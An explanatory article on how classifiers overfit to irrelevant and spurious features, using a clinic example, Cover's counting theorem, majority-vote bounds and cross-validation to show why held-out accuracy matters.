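# Overfitting to irrelevant features, and how held-out data reveals it

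## What it means for a classifier to generalise

A classifier is a learned rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, a scanned digit to one of ten numerals, or a patient to ill or healthy. People build the rule from training examples, whose correct classes they already know, and then use it to classify new inputs. A classifier generalises when its accuracy on the training examples carries over to new inputs. Perfect accuracy on the training examples doesn't guarantee this, as a very small case shows.

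A clinic has records on 20 patients, ten of them ill:

| Patient number | Temperature (°C) | Cough | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4071 | 38.9 | yes | ill |
| 4072 | 36.6 | no | healthy |
| 4075 | 36.9 | yes | healthy |
| 4080 | 38.2 | no | ill |
| (16 more rows) | | | |

Each column to the left of the diagnosis is a feature, a property of an input that a classifier can use. The diagnosis is the label, the correct class for that patient. Suppose a programmer writes a classifier that stores the 20 patient numbers with their diagnoses. It returns the stored diagnosis for any of those numbers and "healthy" for any other number. Its training accuracy, the share of training examples it labels correctly, is 100%.

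When patient 21 arrives, the number isn't in the store, so the classifier answers "healthy". If half the people who come to this clinic are ill, that answer is wrong half the time, which is no better than flipping a coin.

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) describes how a program called FOCUS can lead a classifier to generalise badly. FOCUS searches for the smallest set of features that determines every label in the training data. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it will pick the social security number alone, since no two patients share one. Any learning method that then uses only that feature will do very badly on new patients.

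A real training procedure can produce the memorising rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a version that predicts whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. It also makes no errors in training and is wrong half the time afterwards. They then ask the reader to show that a polynomial with a threshold can behave in exactly the same way. A procedure that searches through polynomials for one with no training errors can therefore return the memoriser, even if nobody intended it. They call this overfitting, meaning that the classifier fits accidents of the training sample and is less accurate on new cases from the same source as a result.

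### Why the training score flatters

The clinic could have found this out by keeping some patients back. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a patient's features and *y* for the label, and suppose that *m* patients played no part in building *f*. Then

$$\text{held-out accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_j)=y_j\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the classifier labels patient *j* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity that the clinic really cares about concerns everyone who might walk in, which statisticians call the population. For a patient drawn at random from it, with features *X* and label *Y*,

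$$\text{error on the population} = P\big(f(X)\neq Y\big)$$

Nobody can compute this one directly, because that would take a diagnosis for every possible patient. Held-out accuracy estimates one minus it.

Training accuracy is calculated in the same way as held-out accuracy, but on the training patients. It is a biased estimate of accuracy on the population, too high on average. A rule that a doctor fixes before looking at any records, such as "ill if the temperature is above 38", doesn't have this problem. The rule has the same probability of being wrong about each patient drawn from the population, and that probability is its population error. Its expected error rate on the 20 patients in the table is therefore equal to its population error, so its score on the table is an unbiased estimate. This argument no longer holds once the records of those 20 patients are used to choose the rule.

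Choosing between just two rules is enough to inflate accuracy on the data used to choose. Suppose each rule classifies every patient by an independent coin toss. A rule picked in advance gets an average of 10 out of 20 patients right. If both rules are tried on the 20 patients in the table and the better one is kept, it averages about 11.25 right, or 56%, but still has only a 50% chance of being right about patient 21. A real training procedure compares far more than two rules.

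Training accuracy also can't reliably rank classifiers. *Error and Validation* (2014), a set of lecture notes from a Carnegie Mellon statistics course, explains that such a ranking would work only if the gap between training error and error on new data were the same for every classifier, and it essentially never is. In the clinic, no rule based on temperature can beat the memoriser on the 20 training patients, however much better it does on the next 200.

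Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, split the error on the population into the error on the training sample and a remainder, which they call the generalisation gap. For the memoriser, the gap is 50 percentage points. A small gap doesn't by itself make a classifier useful. A classifier that answers "healthy" for everybody has no gap, because it is right on half of the table and half of the population.

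### Irrelevant, spurious and core features

The memoriser fails because a patient number has nothing to do with illness. Classifiers can also fail by using features that correlate with the label in the data somebody happened to collect. These cases are easier to distinguish with photographs, so suppose someone wants a classifier that tells cows from camels.

In photographs of cows and camels, the serial number that the camera gives each file is an irrelevant feature. It carries no information about the label in the population, though it may match the labels by chance in a small sample. The hump is a core feature because it is correlated with the label both in the collected photographs and wherever the classifier will be used. The background is a spurious feature. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so the background is correlated with the label throughout the collection,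 but this correlation fails for photographs of cows on a beach.

A feature that carries no information about the label on its own can still be informative in combination with another. Suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end. Knowing the position of one switch leaves a fifty-fifty chance that the light is on, but the two positions together determine whether it is. A definition that considered features one at a time would therefore classify both switches as irrelevant. John and colleagues found this problem when they compared the definitions then in use. Under their stricter definition, a feature is irrelevant only if learning its value never changes the probability of the label, whichever other features one already knows.

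In real photographs, deciding which features are core and which are spurious takes judgement. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts a visual feature as core if it is part of the object's definition, as limbs are for a dog, but notes that even its more formal definition is incomplete, because other causes may link the features to the label. *DDB* (2025) instead counts a feature as core if it causally determines the label. Its example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to train classifiers to tell blond people from everyone else. Hair colour is core for this task. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so being a woman and having long hair both correlate with the label "blond", and a classifier that uses them will fail on blond men.

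Artificial data avoid disputes about which features are irrelevant, because the experimenter decides how each feature is generated. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave each example a label and a second attribute, both either +1 or −1, which agreed in 90% of the training examples. They generated 100 noisy numbers from the label, called the core features, and another 100 from the attribute, called the spurious features. A classifier that recovered the attribute perfectly and ignored the core features would be right on 90% of such data and wrong on the rest.

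### What a fresh draw removes

In a variant of the clinic example, the ten ill patients come from a fever ward whose patient numbers all begin with 7, and the ten healthy ones come from a check-up service whose numbers all begin with 4. A classifier that uses only the first digit labels all 20 correctly, as well as the next 200 patients from those two places. At a hospital that numbers people in order of arrival, it does no better than guessing.

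In the original clinic, the numbers matched the diagnoses by chance among 20 particular people, so the match would disappear in a new sample from the same source. A correlation created by the way the data was collected would reappear, because the same process would produce it again. A random split, which holds out some patients at random, therefore exposes the memoriser. With the two wards, it would give the first-digit rule a perfect held-out score, and that score would correctly measure how well the rule does on more patients from those two wards.

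Statisticians call any correlation that isn't causal "spurious", whether or not it holds in new data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate both cases with the moon. In one small sample, the moon's phase correlates with air pollution, but the correlation disappears in a new sample. The height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night, and this correlation persists because the moon's phase drives both. Changing the tide wouldn't change the light, so the second correlation is also spurious, but it could still be used to predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the sky.

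Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 defined "spurious" causally. The most common definition, used in 126 papers, was that a correlation is spurious if it fails to hold on unseen data; 104 defined it by relevance to the task, and smaller numbers by what a human would use or by social harm. Defining a spurious feature by its failure in use follows the most common definition and shares a weakness that Bell and Wang point out: researchers rarely specify which unseen data they mean. No correlation holds everywhere, so calling a feature spurious only makes sense once someone has specified where the classifier will be used. Grass, for example, may be a useful sign of a cow for a camera fixed to a fence on a dairy farm.

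### Linear classifiers, neural networks and language models

Most classifiers compute a class from the input's features instead of storing a table. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and picks the class according to whether the total is above or below a threshold. Hardt and Recht recount that Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 Perceptron did this with images of 20 by 20 pixels, and adjusted its weights slightly whenever it misclassified a training image.

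A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers, with a simple non-linear step between them, so later layers work on features that earlier ones computed. Its designers don't have to list the features in advance, and usually can't easily tell which ones it has learned.

Gradient descent is the usual way of setting the weights. It measures the error on the training examples with a number called the loss, works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step that way, many times over. The common variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses one or a few randomly chosen examples at each step. The calculation uses only the training examples and not the population, so any success on new cases is a by-product of lowering the training error.

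A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. People can use it as a classifier by giving it an email, for example, and asking whether it is spam, or by training a small classifier on the numbers the network computes internally.

Many classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold to choose a class, so their accuracy depends on the threshold. Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a classifier that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate. The AUC (also written AUROC) avoids both problems. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two ill patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an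 ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. The classifier that always answers "healthy" gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

### Training, validation and test data

The train-test split is about as old as machine learning. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, began scanning 1,800 letters and digits handwritten by 50 people. Woody Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs, asked for a copy, trained his recogniser on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other 10. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first use of such a split. The recogniser got about 60% of the test characters wrong. With 36 possible characters, random guessing would get 97% wrong, so the recogniser had learned something that applied to new people's handwriting, though not nearly enough to be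 useful.

Two sets are enough only if the builder makes no choices after looking at the held-out score. In practice there are always choices, such as how many layers a network should have or how long to train it. In the lecture slides *Methodology*, Sheldon (2014) distinguishes two uses of held-out data with an example in which the US Postal Service uses a classifier to tell 4s from 9s and loses a dollar on every mistake. The first use is to choose the classifier setting that will make the fewest mistakes, and the second is to estimate how much money to budget for mistakes next year.

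Validation data are used to choose a classifier's settings. The builder trains one classifier per setting on the training data and keeps the one that does best on the validation data. Because its validation score is the best of several, that score is on average too high, for the same reason as with the two coin-tossing rules. A fair estimate therefore needs a third set, the test data, which played no part in training or choosing the classifier. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in a textbook page that Sheldon reproduces, recommend keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, and give 50% for training and 25% each for validation and testing as a typical division. When there are too few examples to divide three ways, builders use cross-validation, which repeats the split so that each part of the data is held out in turn.

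Authors use these names inconsistently, and some call the validation set the test set. A true test set is one whose score nobody has used to make a decision. Fewer sets meet that standard than are called test sets. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) observes that researchers rarely use a held-out set only once, and cites the ImageNet image-recognition competition, where entrants used the same set many times.

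A test score also depends on where the test examples come from. The US standards institute NIST released a collection of handwritten digits in which Census Bureau employees had written the training examples and high-school students the test examples. To make MNIST, for years the standard benchmark for reading digits, researchers mixed the two groups' digits and split them again into training and test sets. A test score on MNIST therefore measures how well a classifier reads more digits from the same mixture. Unlike a score on the original split, it doesn't measure how well a classifier trained on the employees' digits reads the students' digits.

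## How irrelevant features produce a perfect training score

A patient number is only one irrelevant feature, and a real table can contain thousands. Suppose the clinic adds 1,000 columns to its table of 20 patients and fills each entry by tossing a coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A programmer then searches for a column that predicts which patients are ill, reading 1 as "ill" and 0 as "healthy".

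### One feature picked from a thousand

A column of 20 coin tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. The number of ways that agree with exactly *k* of the 20 diagnoses is the binomial coefficient $\binom{20}{k}$, the number of ways to choose *k* patients out of 20. The chance that a column gets at least 17 diagnoses right is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{1140+190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.0013$$

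17 matches would be remarkable for a column that the programmer named in advance. But among 1,000 columns, we expect about 1.3 to do this well, and the chance of finding at least one is 72%. The best column has a 99.7% chance of getting 16 or more right, which means a training accuracy of at least 80%. Its value for patient 21 is another coin toss, so it has a 50% chance of being right.

Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace overfitting to this kind of search, in which a program scores many candidates on the training data and keeps the highest scorer. One of several corrections they discuss, the Bonferroni adjustment, takes the chance that a single feature would reach a given score by luck and multiplies it by the number of features compared. The product is an upper limit on the chance that any of them would reach that score by luck. For 17 matches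 the product is 1.3, so finding such a column is no evidence that it is relevant. For 19 matches it is 0.02, so a column in this table would have to get 19 of the 20 diagnoses right for its success to be surprising.

Another correction, randomisation testing, needs no formula. The programmer shuffles the diagnoses among the patients, repeats the whole search, and records the best score. Doing this a few hundred times shows how high the best score can get by chance alone. Cross-validation also exposes a column that fits only by chance, provided that the program chooses a column again for each training part, using only the data in that part.

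### A feature with many values

Probably none of the 1,000 columns matches all 20 diagnoses, since the expected number that do is about 0.001. A feature with many different values can fit the diagnoses much better, because a program can assign a class to each value separately.

The University of Waikato demonstrates this in a lesson on Weka, its machine-learning software. The lesson uses OneR, a method that builds a rule from a single feature. For each feature, OneR cuts the values into ranges and predicts the most common class among the training examples in each range. It then keeps the feature whose rule makes the fewest training errors. One setting roughly controls the minimum number of training examples in each range. If the minimum is one, OneR can cut the temperatures in a table of 14 days' weather into about 14 ranges and make no training errors.

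The lesson's next example is a larger table of medical measurements, labelled with the results of a diabetes test. Always predicting the more common result gives an accuracy of 65%. With the usual minimum of six, OneR picks blood glucose concentration and gets a cross-validated accuracy of 71.5%. With a minimum of one, it instead picks a score called the diabetes pedigree function and gives nearly every value its own branch. Training accuracy rises to 87.5%, but cross-validated accuracy falls to 57%, which is lower than the 65% from always predicting the more common result.

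The pedigree score may well carry some information about diabetes. The rule fails because it divides the score so finely that most branches record the results of only one or a few patients. With one branch per patient, it would work the same way as the memoriser that stored patient numbers.

### Combining features: Cover's theorem

A classifier can also combine several features that are individually useless. If each label is decided by a coin toss, and is therefore unrelated to every feature, how often can a linear classifier label every training example correctly?

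With two features, each patient is a point on a graph, and a linear classifier is a straight line with "ill" on one side and "healthy" on the other. With three features the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions. If some such boundary puts every patient on the correct side, the labelling is linearly separable.

There are 2^*N* ways to label *N* patients as ill or healthy. The function-counting theorem, usually credited to a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, gives the number of them that are linearly separable. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already set it out in a report for the US Air Force, where he credited earlier proofs, including one by the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. For *p* features and a boundary that may lie anywhere, the number is

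$$S(N,p)=2\sum_{k=0}^{p}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

with every term beyond *k* = *N* − 1 equal to zero.

The theorem requires the points to be in general position. With two features, this means no three patients lie on one line; with three features, no four lie on one plane, and so on. Random measurements with many decimal places satisfy this condition with probability 1. Columns of coin tosses may not, because two patients can have the same entry in every column, and no classifier can then give them different labels. Reed and Marks (1999) note in their neural network textbook, *Neural Smithing*, that the number of separable labellings may be much lower when the condition fails.

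The proof adds one patient at a time (Orhan, 2014, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*). Each separable labelling of the first *N* patients produces either one or two separable labellings of *N* + 1 patients. It produces two if some boundary that separates the old patients according to that labelling can pass exactly through the new patient's point, because a tiny shift of the boundary one way or the other then classifies the new patient as ill or healthy. If no such boundary can reach the new point, they all put the new patient in the same class, and the old labelling produces only one.

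The new total is therefore the old total plus the number of old labellings whose boundary can pass through the new point. Forcing a boundary through a point uses up one of its adjustable numbers, so it has only as much freedom as a boundary with one feature fewer. This gives

$$S(N+1,p)=S(N,p)+S(N,p-1)$$

A single patient can be labelled either ill or healthy, so *S*(1, *p*) = 2. With no features, a classifier can only call everybody ill or everybody healthy, so *S*(*N*, 0) = 2. Applying the recursion repeatedly from these starting values gives Cover's formula.

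With two features, a linear classifier can separate all 8 labellings of three patients. With a fourth patient, it can separate 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the remaining two labellings put one pair of opposite corners in the first class and the other pair in the second. The hallway light with two switches has this pattern, so no linear classifier can predict from the switch positions whether the light is on.

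Dividing *S*(*N*, *p*) by 2^*N* gives the chance that a random labelling is separable. It equals the chance of getting at most *p* heads in *N* − 1 coin tosses. For 20 patients, that means at most *p* heads in 19 tosses:

| Random features | Chance that a linear classifier can label all 20 patients correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 7 | 18% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 11 | 82% |
| 14 | 99% |
| 19 | 100% |

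The last row also follows from school algebra. A classifier with 19 features has 20 adjustable numbers, the 19 weights and an offset (a constant added to the weighted sum). Requiring a score of +1 for every ill patient and −1 for every healthy one gives 20 equations in 20 unknowns. If the points are in general position, the equations have a solution whatever the diagnoses are.

The 50% row is an instance of a general rule that a linear classifier can separate exactly half of all labellings when there are two examples per adjustable weight. Cover therefore proposed this number as the classifier's natural capacity. As the number of features grows, the share of separable labellings falls more abruptly around this point. A classifier with thousands of features can reproduce almost any random labelling of slightly fewer examples than twice its number of weights, but almost none of slightly more.

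Cover also extended the count to curved boundaries. A classifier can produce one by adding squares and products of the original measurements, each with its own weight, and the count depends only on the number of weights. Three measurements, their three squares, their three products and the offset make ten weights, so three random measurements have the same 50% chance of separating 20 patients as nine did with a flat boundary. Five measurements give 21 weights, enough to reproduce any labelling of the 20 patients.

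### What the boundary predicts for a new patient

The boundary is already fixed when patient 21 arrives. This patient's diagnosis is a new coin toss, independent of the earlier diagnoses and of all the patient's features, so it matches the classifier's answer with probability one half. This is true no matter how the program chose the boundary or how well the boundary fits the first 20 patients.

Often the training data don't determine which class a new point is put in. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one boundary that separates the training examples puts it in one class and another such boundary puts it in the other. By the same argument as in the induction, this happens when a separating boundary can pass through the new point, so its probability for a random separable labelling is *S*(*N*, *p* − 1)/*S*(*N*, *p*). With 20 patients and 9 random features, this probability is 65%. With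 19 features it is almost 100%, so nearly every prediction depends on which of the equally perfect boundaries is chosen. Even when all the separating boundaries agree about patient 21, they are right only half the time, because the diagnosis is random.

Win-Vector Blog's *Bad Bayes* shows the effect with standard software. The experiment generated 200 rows with random labels and 400 random features, trained several classifiers on 96 of the rows, and tested them on the other 104:

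| Method | Correct in training (of 96) | Correct on held-out rows (of 104) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96 | 56 |
| Random forest | 96 | 54 |
| Decision tree | 75 | 52 |
| Naive Bayes | 94 | 49 |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so its perfect training score with 400 features and 96 rows is expected from Cover's count. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature separately. The experiment tested it on features that took an unusual value in only two of the 200 rows, imitating phrases that occur in only one or two documents of a collection. Classifying text by such phrases involves a great many features, with almost no data on each.

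These results concern random labels, but real labels are usually related to the features. The 37steps blog post *curse of dimensionality* describes how a teacher of pattern recognition used Cover's count for 25 years to warn students against having many features. A common rule of thumb limited the number of features to half the number of examples. The teacher dropped the explanation after neural networks and other methods repeatedly gave good results with more features than the rule allowed. The mathematics was correct, but people choose problems and measurements for which similar cases tend to belong to the same class, so the labellings they meet in practice are far from random.

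Reed and Marks make the related point that a line can divide two well-separated clusters, however many points they contain. We can therefore predict little from Cover's count about how a classifier will do on new patients in a real clinic, but we can use it to judge how much to conclude from a perfect training score. With 19 features and 20 patients, a linear classifier could have achieved that score whatever the diagnoses were, so the score is no evidence that the features are useful.

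### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

Some methods can reach zero training error even with few features. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of tests, such as "is the temperature above 38?", and each answer leads to another test or to a final class. A program grows the tree by splitting the training examples into smaller and smaller groups. If it continues until each group contains only one class, the tree makes no training errors. The program can always reach this point unless two examples have identical features but different labels, because it can keep splitting until only examples with identical features share a group.

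A single random measurement with enough decimal places is therefore enough for a tree to score perfectly on the training data. The tree in the Win-Vector experiment got only 75 of 96 right because the software stopped splitting earlier. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown on a random selection of the training examples, and it can reach a perfect score in the same way.

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new example the label of the training example whose features are closest to its own, by some measure of distance. Each training example is at distance zero from itself, so the rule gives it its own label as long as no example with a different label has identical features. If this holds for every training example, the training error is zero, even if the labels came from coin tosses.

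Irrelevant features also outweigh the useful ones in the distance between patients. Suppose that one yes-or-no feature determines the diagnosis perfectly and that the clinic adds its 1,000 columns of coin tosses. Two patients will differ in about 500 of those columns, give or take 16. Differing on the useful feature adds only 1 to that count, so it hardly affects which patient is nearest.

### More examples, fewer features and smaller weights

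Lucky matches quickly become rarer as the number of examples grows. If the clinic had 40 patients instead of 20, a column of coin tosses would need 34 matches to reach the same 85% accuracy. The expected number of columns that do so, out of 1,000, falls from 1.3 to 0.004. The chance that nine random features can separate every patient falls from 50% with 20 patients to 3% with 30 and 0.05% with 40.

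As a result, adding data can make a classifier look worse. Language Log's *When more data makes things worse…* reports a simulation in which a linear method used 50 random features to classify between 50 and 800 imaginary subjects, with no held-out data. Its apparent accuracy fell as the number of subjects grew, although the features were always useless. By Cover's count, a boundary that separates the classes perfectly always exists for up to 51 subjects, and for 102 subjects it exists half the time.

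The same post discusses a 2021 meta-analysis by Visar Berisha and colleagues of studies that detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech. The smaller studies reported higher accuracy. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but a commenter on the post points out that small studies can also get high scores by selecting patients who are easy to tell apart.

Using fewer features helps for the same reason as using more examples. Searching 100 columns of coin tosses instead of 1,000 lowers the expected number of columns with 17 or more matches to 0.13. In Cover's table, going from nine features to four lowers the chance of a perfect score from 50% to 1%.

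This reduction is real only if nobody used the labels to decide which features to keep. A programmer who starts with 1,000 columns of random measurements has 499,500 pairs to choose from. Each pair has a 0.036% chance of separating all 20 patients perfectly, so about 180 pairs are expected to do so. The final classifier would look simple because it uses only two features, but those two would have been chosen from about half a million pairs.

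A penalty on large weights restricts the possible decision boundaries without removing any features. During training, the program adds to the loss a multiple of the sum of the weights' squares or absolute values. A large weight then lowers the total loss only if it reduces the training error by more than it increases the penalty.

Suppose a classifier is trained to score ill patients +1 and healthy ones −1. If an ill and a healthy patient have the values 1 and 0 on some feature, a weight of 2 gives them these scores. If their values are 0.51 and 0.50, the weight has to be 200. Both separations count equally in Cover's theorem, which doesn't depend on the size of the weights. If training penalizes large weights, however, the penalty for the second separation is so large that the sum of error and penalty is usually lower when one of the two patients remains misclassified. The training score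 falls, and the classifier loses much of its ability to reproduce arbitrary labels.

An ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, also tends to set many of them to exactly zero. When only a few features matter and some training labels are wrong, theory suggests that such methods can tolerate a very large number of irrelevant features. According to results cited in *Tight bounds for maximum $\ell_1$-margin classifiers* (2022), the best achievable error depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, which doubles when the number rises from 1,000 to a million.

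The classifiers that achieve this don't fit every training label. The paper's own theorem is about a classifier that does, while keeping the sum of the absolute values of its weights as small as possible. This classifier's error also shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, but at a much slower, logarithmic rate. The paper attributes the slower rate to fitting labels that are wrong.

### When a good classifier contains mostly irrelevant features

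Helmbold and Long (2012) argue in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* that removing every feature that isn't clearly relevant can be a serious mistake when many features are each slightly informative. Their example is a classifier that takes a majority vote of *n* features. Each feature is a yes-or-no measurement that counts as one vote for "ill" or "healthy", and the classifier predicts the class with more votes.

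Suppose *K* of the *n* features are relevant, and each agrees with the label with probability ½ + γ. The other *n* − *K* are irrelevant and agree with probability ½. On average, the share of correct votes is ½ + γ*K*/*n*. The classifier makes a mistake only if the actual share falls to one half or lower, which is at least γ*K*/*n* below its average.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how often this happens. If *n* votes are independent, the chance that the share of correct ones falls at least η below its average is no more than exp(−2η²*n*). Putting γ*K*/*n* in place of η gives

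$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{2(\gamma K)^2}{n}\right)$$

For example, let γ = 0.1, so that each relevant feature is right 60% of the time, and let *n* = 10,000. With 1,000 relevant features, (γ*K*)² is 10,000 and the bound is exp(−2), or about 0.14. With 2,000, the bound is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The actual error rates are lower, roughly 2% and 0.003%, even though 90% and 80% of the votes are pure noise.

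The vote works because the irrelevant features mostly cancel each other out. With 10,000 votes, the number of correct ones typically varies by about 50 either way by chance. The relevant features add an average of 100 correct votes in the first case and 200 in the second. Their contribution grows in proportion to their number, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the total number of votes.

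Irrelevant features still do harm in this calculation. If only the 1,000 relevant features voted, the bound would be about two in a billion. But nobody can identify those features from few training examples, because a test strict enough to keep out most of the irrelevant features also throws away most of the relevant ones.

Helmbold and Long simulated this with 100 training examples and 100,000 features, of which 1,000 were relevant with γ = 0.1. Their program kept a feature, or its reverse, if it matched more than a chosen share of the training labels. The binomial calculation used for the coin tosses shows what the choice involves:

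| Matches required, out of 100 | Relevant features kept | Irrelevant features kept | Approximate accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 8 | 81% |
| 65 | 179 | 348 | 94% |

The stricter rule gives a classifier whose features are mostly relevant, but it performs much worse. In the simulation, too, the most accurate classifiers used mainly irrelevant features and exceeded 90% accuracy, while those in which less than a quarter of the features were irrelevant performed far worse. The 100 examples were too few to tell confidently whether any single feature was relevant.

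Helmbold and Long also prove that selective methods can do worse than the inclusive vote. If the expected share of relevant features in a method's classifiers is at least λ, there are conditions under which its error stays at or above about λ/4 while the inclusive vote's error goes to zero. In these conditions, the relevant features become weaker but more numerous. If at least half of the chosen features must be relevant, for instance, the selective method's error stays at about 12.5% or more. Helmbold and Long add that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the individual features it uses are relevant, since most of them may be noise.

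The bound assumes that features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, so knowing the value of one doesn't help predict another. If the 9,000 irrelevant features were copies of a single coin toss, they would all vote the same way and outvote the 1,000 relevant ones every time. Helmbold and Long show that a weaker bound holds if each feature depends on at most *r* others, with the exponent divided by *r* + 1 and a factor proportional to *r* + 1 in front. Medical measurements often depend heavily on one another, so the simple bound would be too optimistic for many real tables. The argument also requires some features to be relevant. With *K* = 0, the bound is 1 and the vote is right half the time.

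*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) studies a linear classifier that, unlike the majority vote, tries to fit every training label. Of all the boundaries that separate the training examples, it uses the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest example. Chatterji and Long simulated 100 training examples with 100 relevant features, each of which agreed with the true label with probability 0.7, and up to 2,900 irrelevant features. They also flipped 5% of the labels.

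The classifier fitted every training label in every run, including the wrong ones. As the number of features rose above 100, its error on new examples first fell and then rose. Irrelevant features can help because they let the classifier fit a mislabelled patient without greatly changing the weights on the relevant features. A combination of irrelevant values that singles out that patient will usually have little effect on anyone else. When there are too many irrelevant features, their noise overwhelms the relevant ones. Chatterji and Long's error bound, like the one for the vote, improves with the square of the number of relevant features and worsens with the total number of features.

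A classifier that gives features unequal weights may need far fewer relevant ones. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables to classify the rows of a new table without further training. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested it on artificial data with two informative features, and increased the total from 4 features to 512 by adding random ones. The AUC stayed high and stable, and the network's attention weights, which control how much each feature contributes to its calculations, remained concentrated on the informative features. An equal vote of 512 features with only two relevant ones would be almost useless, since the bound above would be 0.996 even if both were always right.

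## What leaving data out measures, and how precisely

The clinic has to judge its classifier by held-out accuracy, because it can't rely on the training score or on how many of the classifier's features are relevant. Held-out accuracy is only an estimate, and its precision depends on how many patients the clinic leaves out and whether those patients also help train other classifiers in the same test.

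### One untouched held-out set

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies a fraction *a* of the population, and its builder chose it before looking at the *m* held-out patients. It then has probability *a* of being right about each of them, so its held-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of *a*. This holds for any classifier and any *m*.

An unbiased estimate can still miss by a lot. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, treats each held-out example as a coin toss that comes up "correct" with probability *a*. The number of correct answers then follows the binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of held-out accuracy, known as its standard error, is

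$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

For reasonably large *m*, held-out accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of *a* in about 95% of samples. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and the clinic holds out 100 patients, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% margin is about 8. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *m*, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

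The clinic doesn't know *a*, so people usually put the measured accuracy into the formula instead. This fails near 0% and 100%. A classifier that gets 20 out of 20 patients right would have a standard error of zero, which would imply that it is certainly perfect. Kohavi's version avoids this by solving a quadratic equation for the values of *a* that are compatible with the measured score. For 20 out of 20, these values range from 84% to 100%.

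Hoeffding's inequality, which also limited the errors of the majority vote, gives a margin without the normal approximation. Writing *â* for held-out accuracy,

$$P\big(|\hat a-a|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a margin of about 1.36/√*m*:

| Held-out examples | 95% margin at 80% accuracy (binomial) | 95% margin at any accuracy (Hoeffding) |
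|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |

Hoeffding's margins are wider because they hold for every true accuracy and every number of examples. They require a fixed classifier and held-out examples drawn independently from the population of interest. They don't depend on how the classifier works, so a neural network with a billion weights gets the same margin as a doctor's rule of thumb.

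Held-out examples can easily fail to be independent. Suppose 1,000 held-out scans come from 100 patients, ten each, and the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's scans right. The margin of error is then about 8 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent examples, but a programmer who counts scans would report 2.5.

### k-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation

A clinic with 20 patients can hardly spare any for testing. If it holds out a third of them, it trains on 13 and tests on seven, which leaves a margin of roughly 30 points either way. Cross-validation gets a test result from every patient by taking turns:

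1. Shuffle the *n* examples and divide them into *k* folds of equal size.
2. Set one fold aside and train a classifier from scratch on the other *k* − 1.
3. Use that classifier to label the examples in the fold set aside, and record which labels are correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has had its turn.
5. Divide the total number of correct labels by *n*.

If *j*(*i*) is the fold that contains example *i*, and *f*⁽⁻ʲ⁾ is the classifier trained without fold *j*, the result is

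$$\text{cross-validated accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f^{(-j(i))}(x_i)=y_i\}$$

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets *k* = *n*, so each fold is a single example and the clinic trains 20 classifiers on 19 patients each. Five and ten folds are the most common choices. After cross-validation, the builder usually trains a final classifier on all *n* examples and reports the cross-validated accuracy as an estimate of the final classifier's accuracy, even though that classifier was not itself tested.

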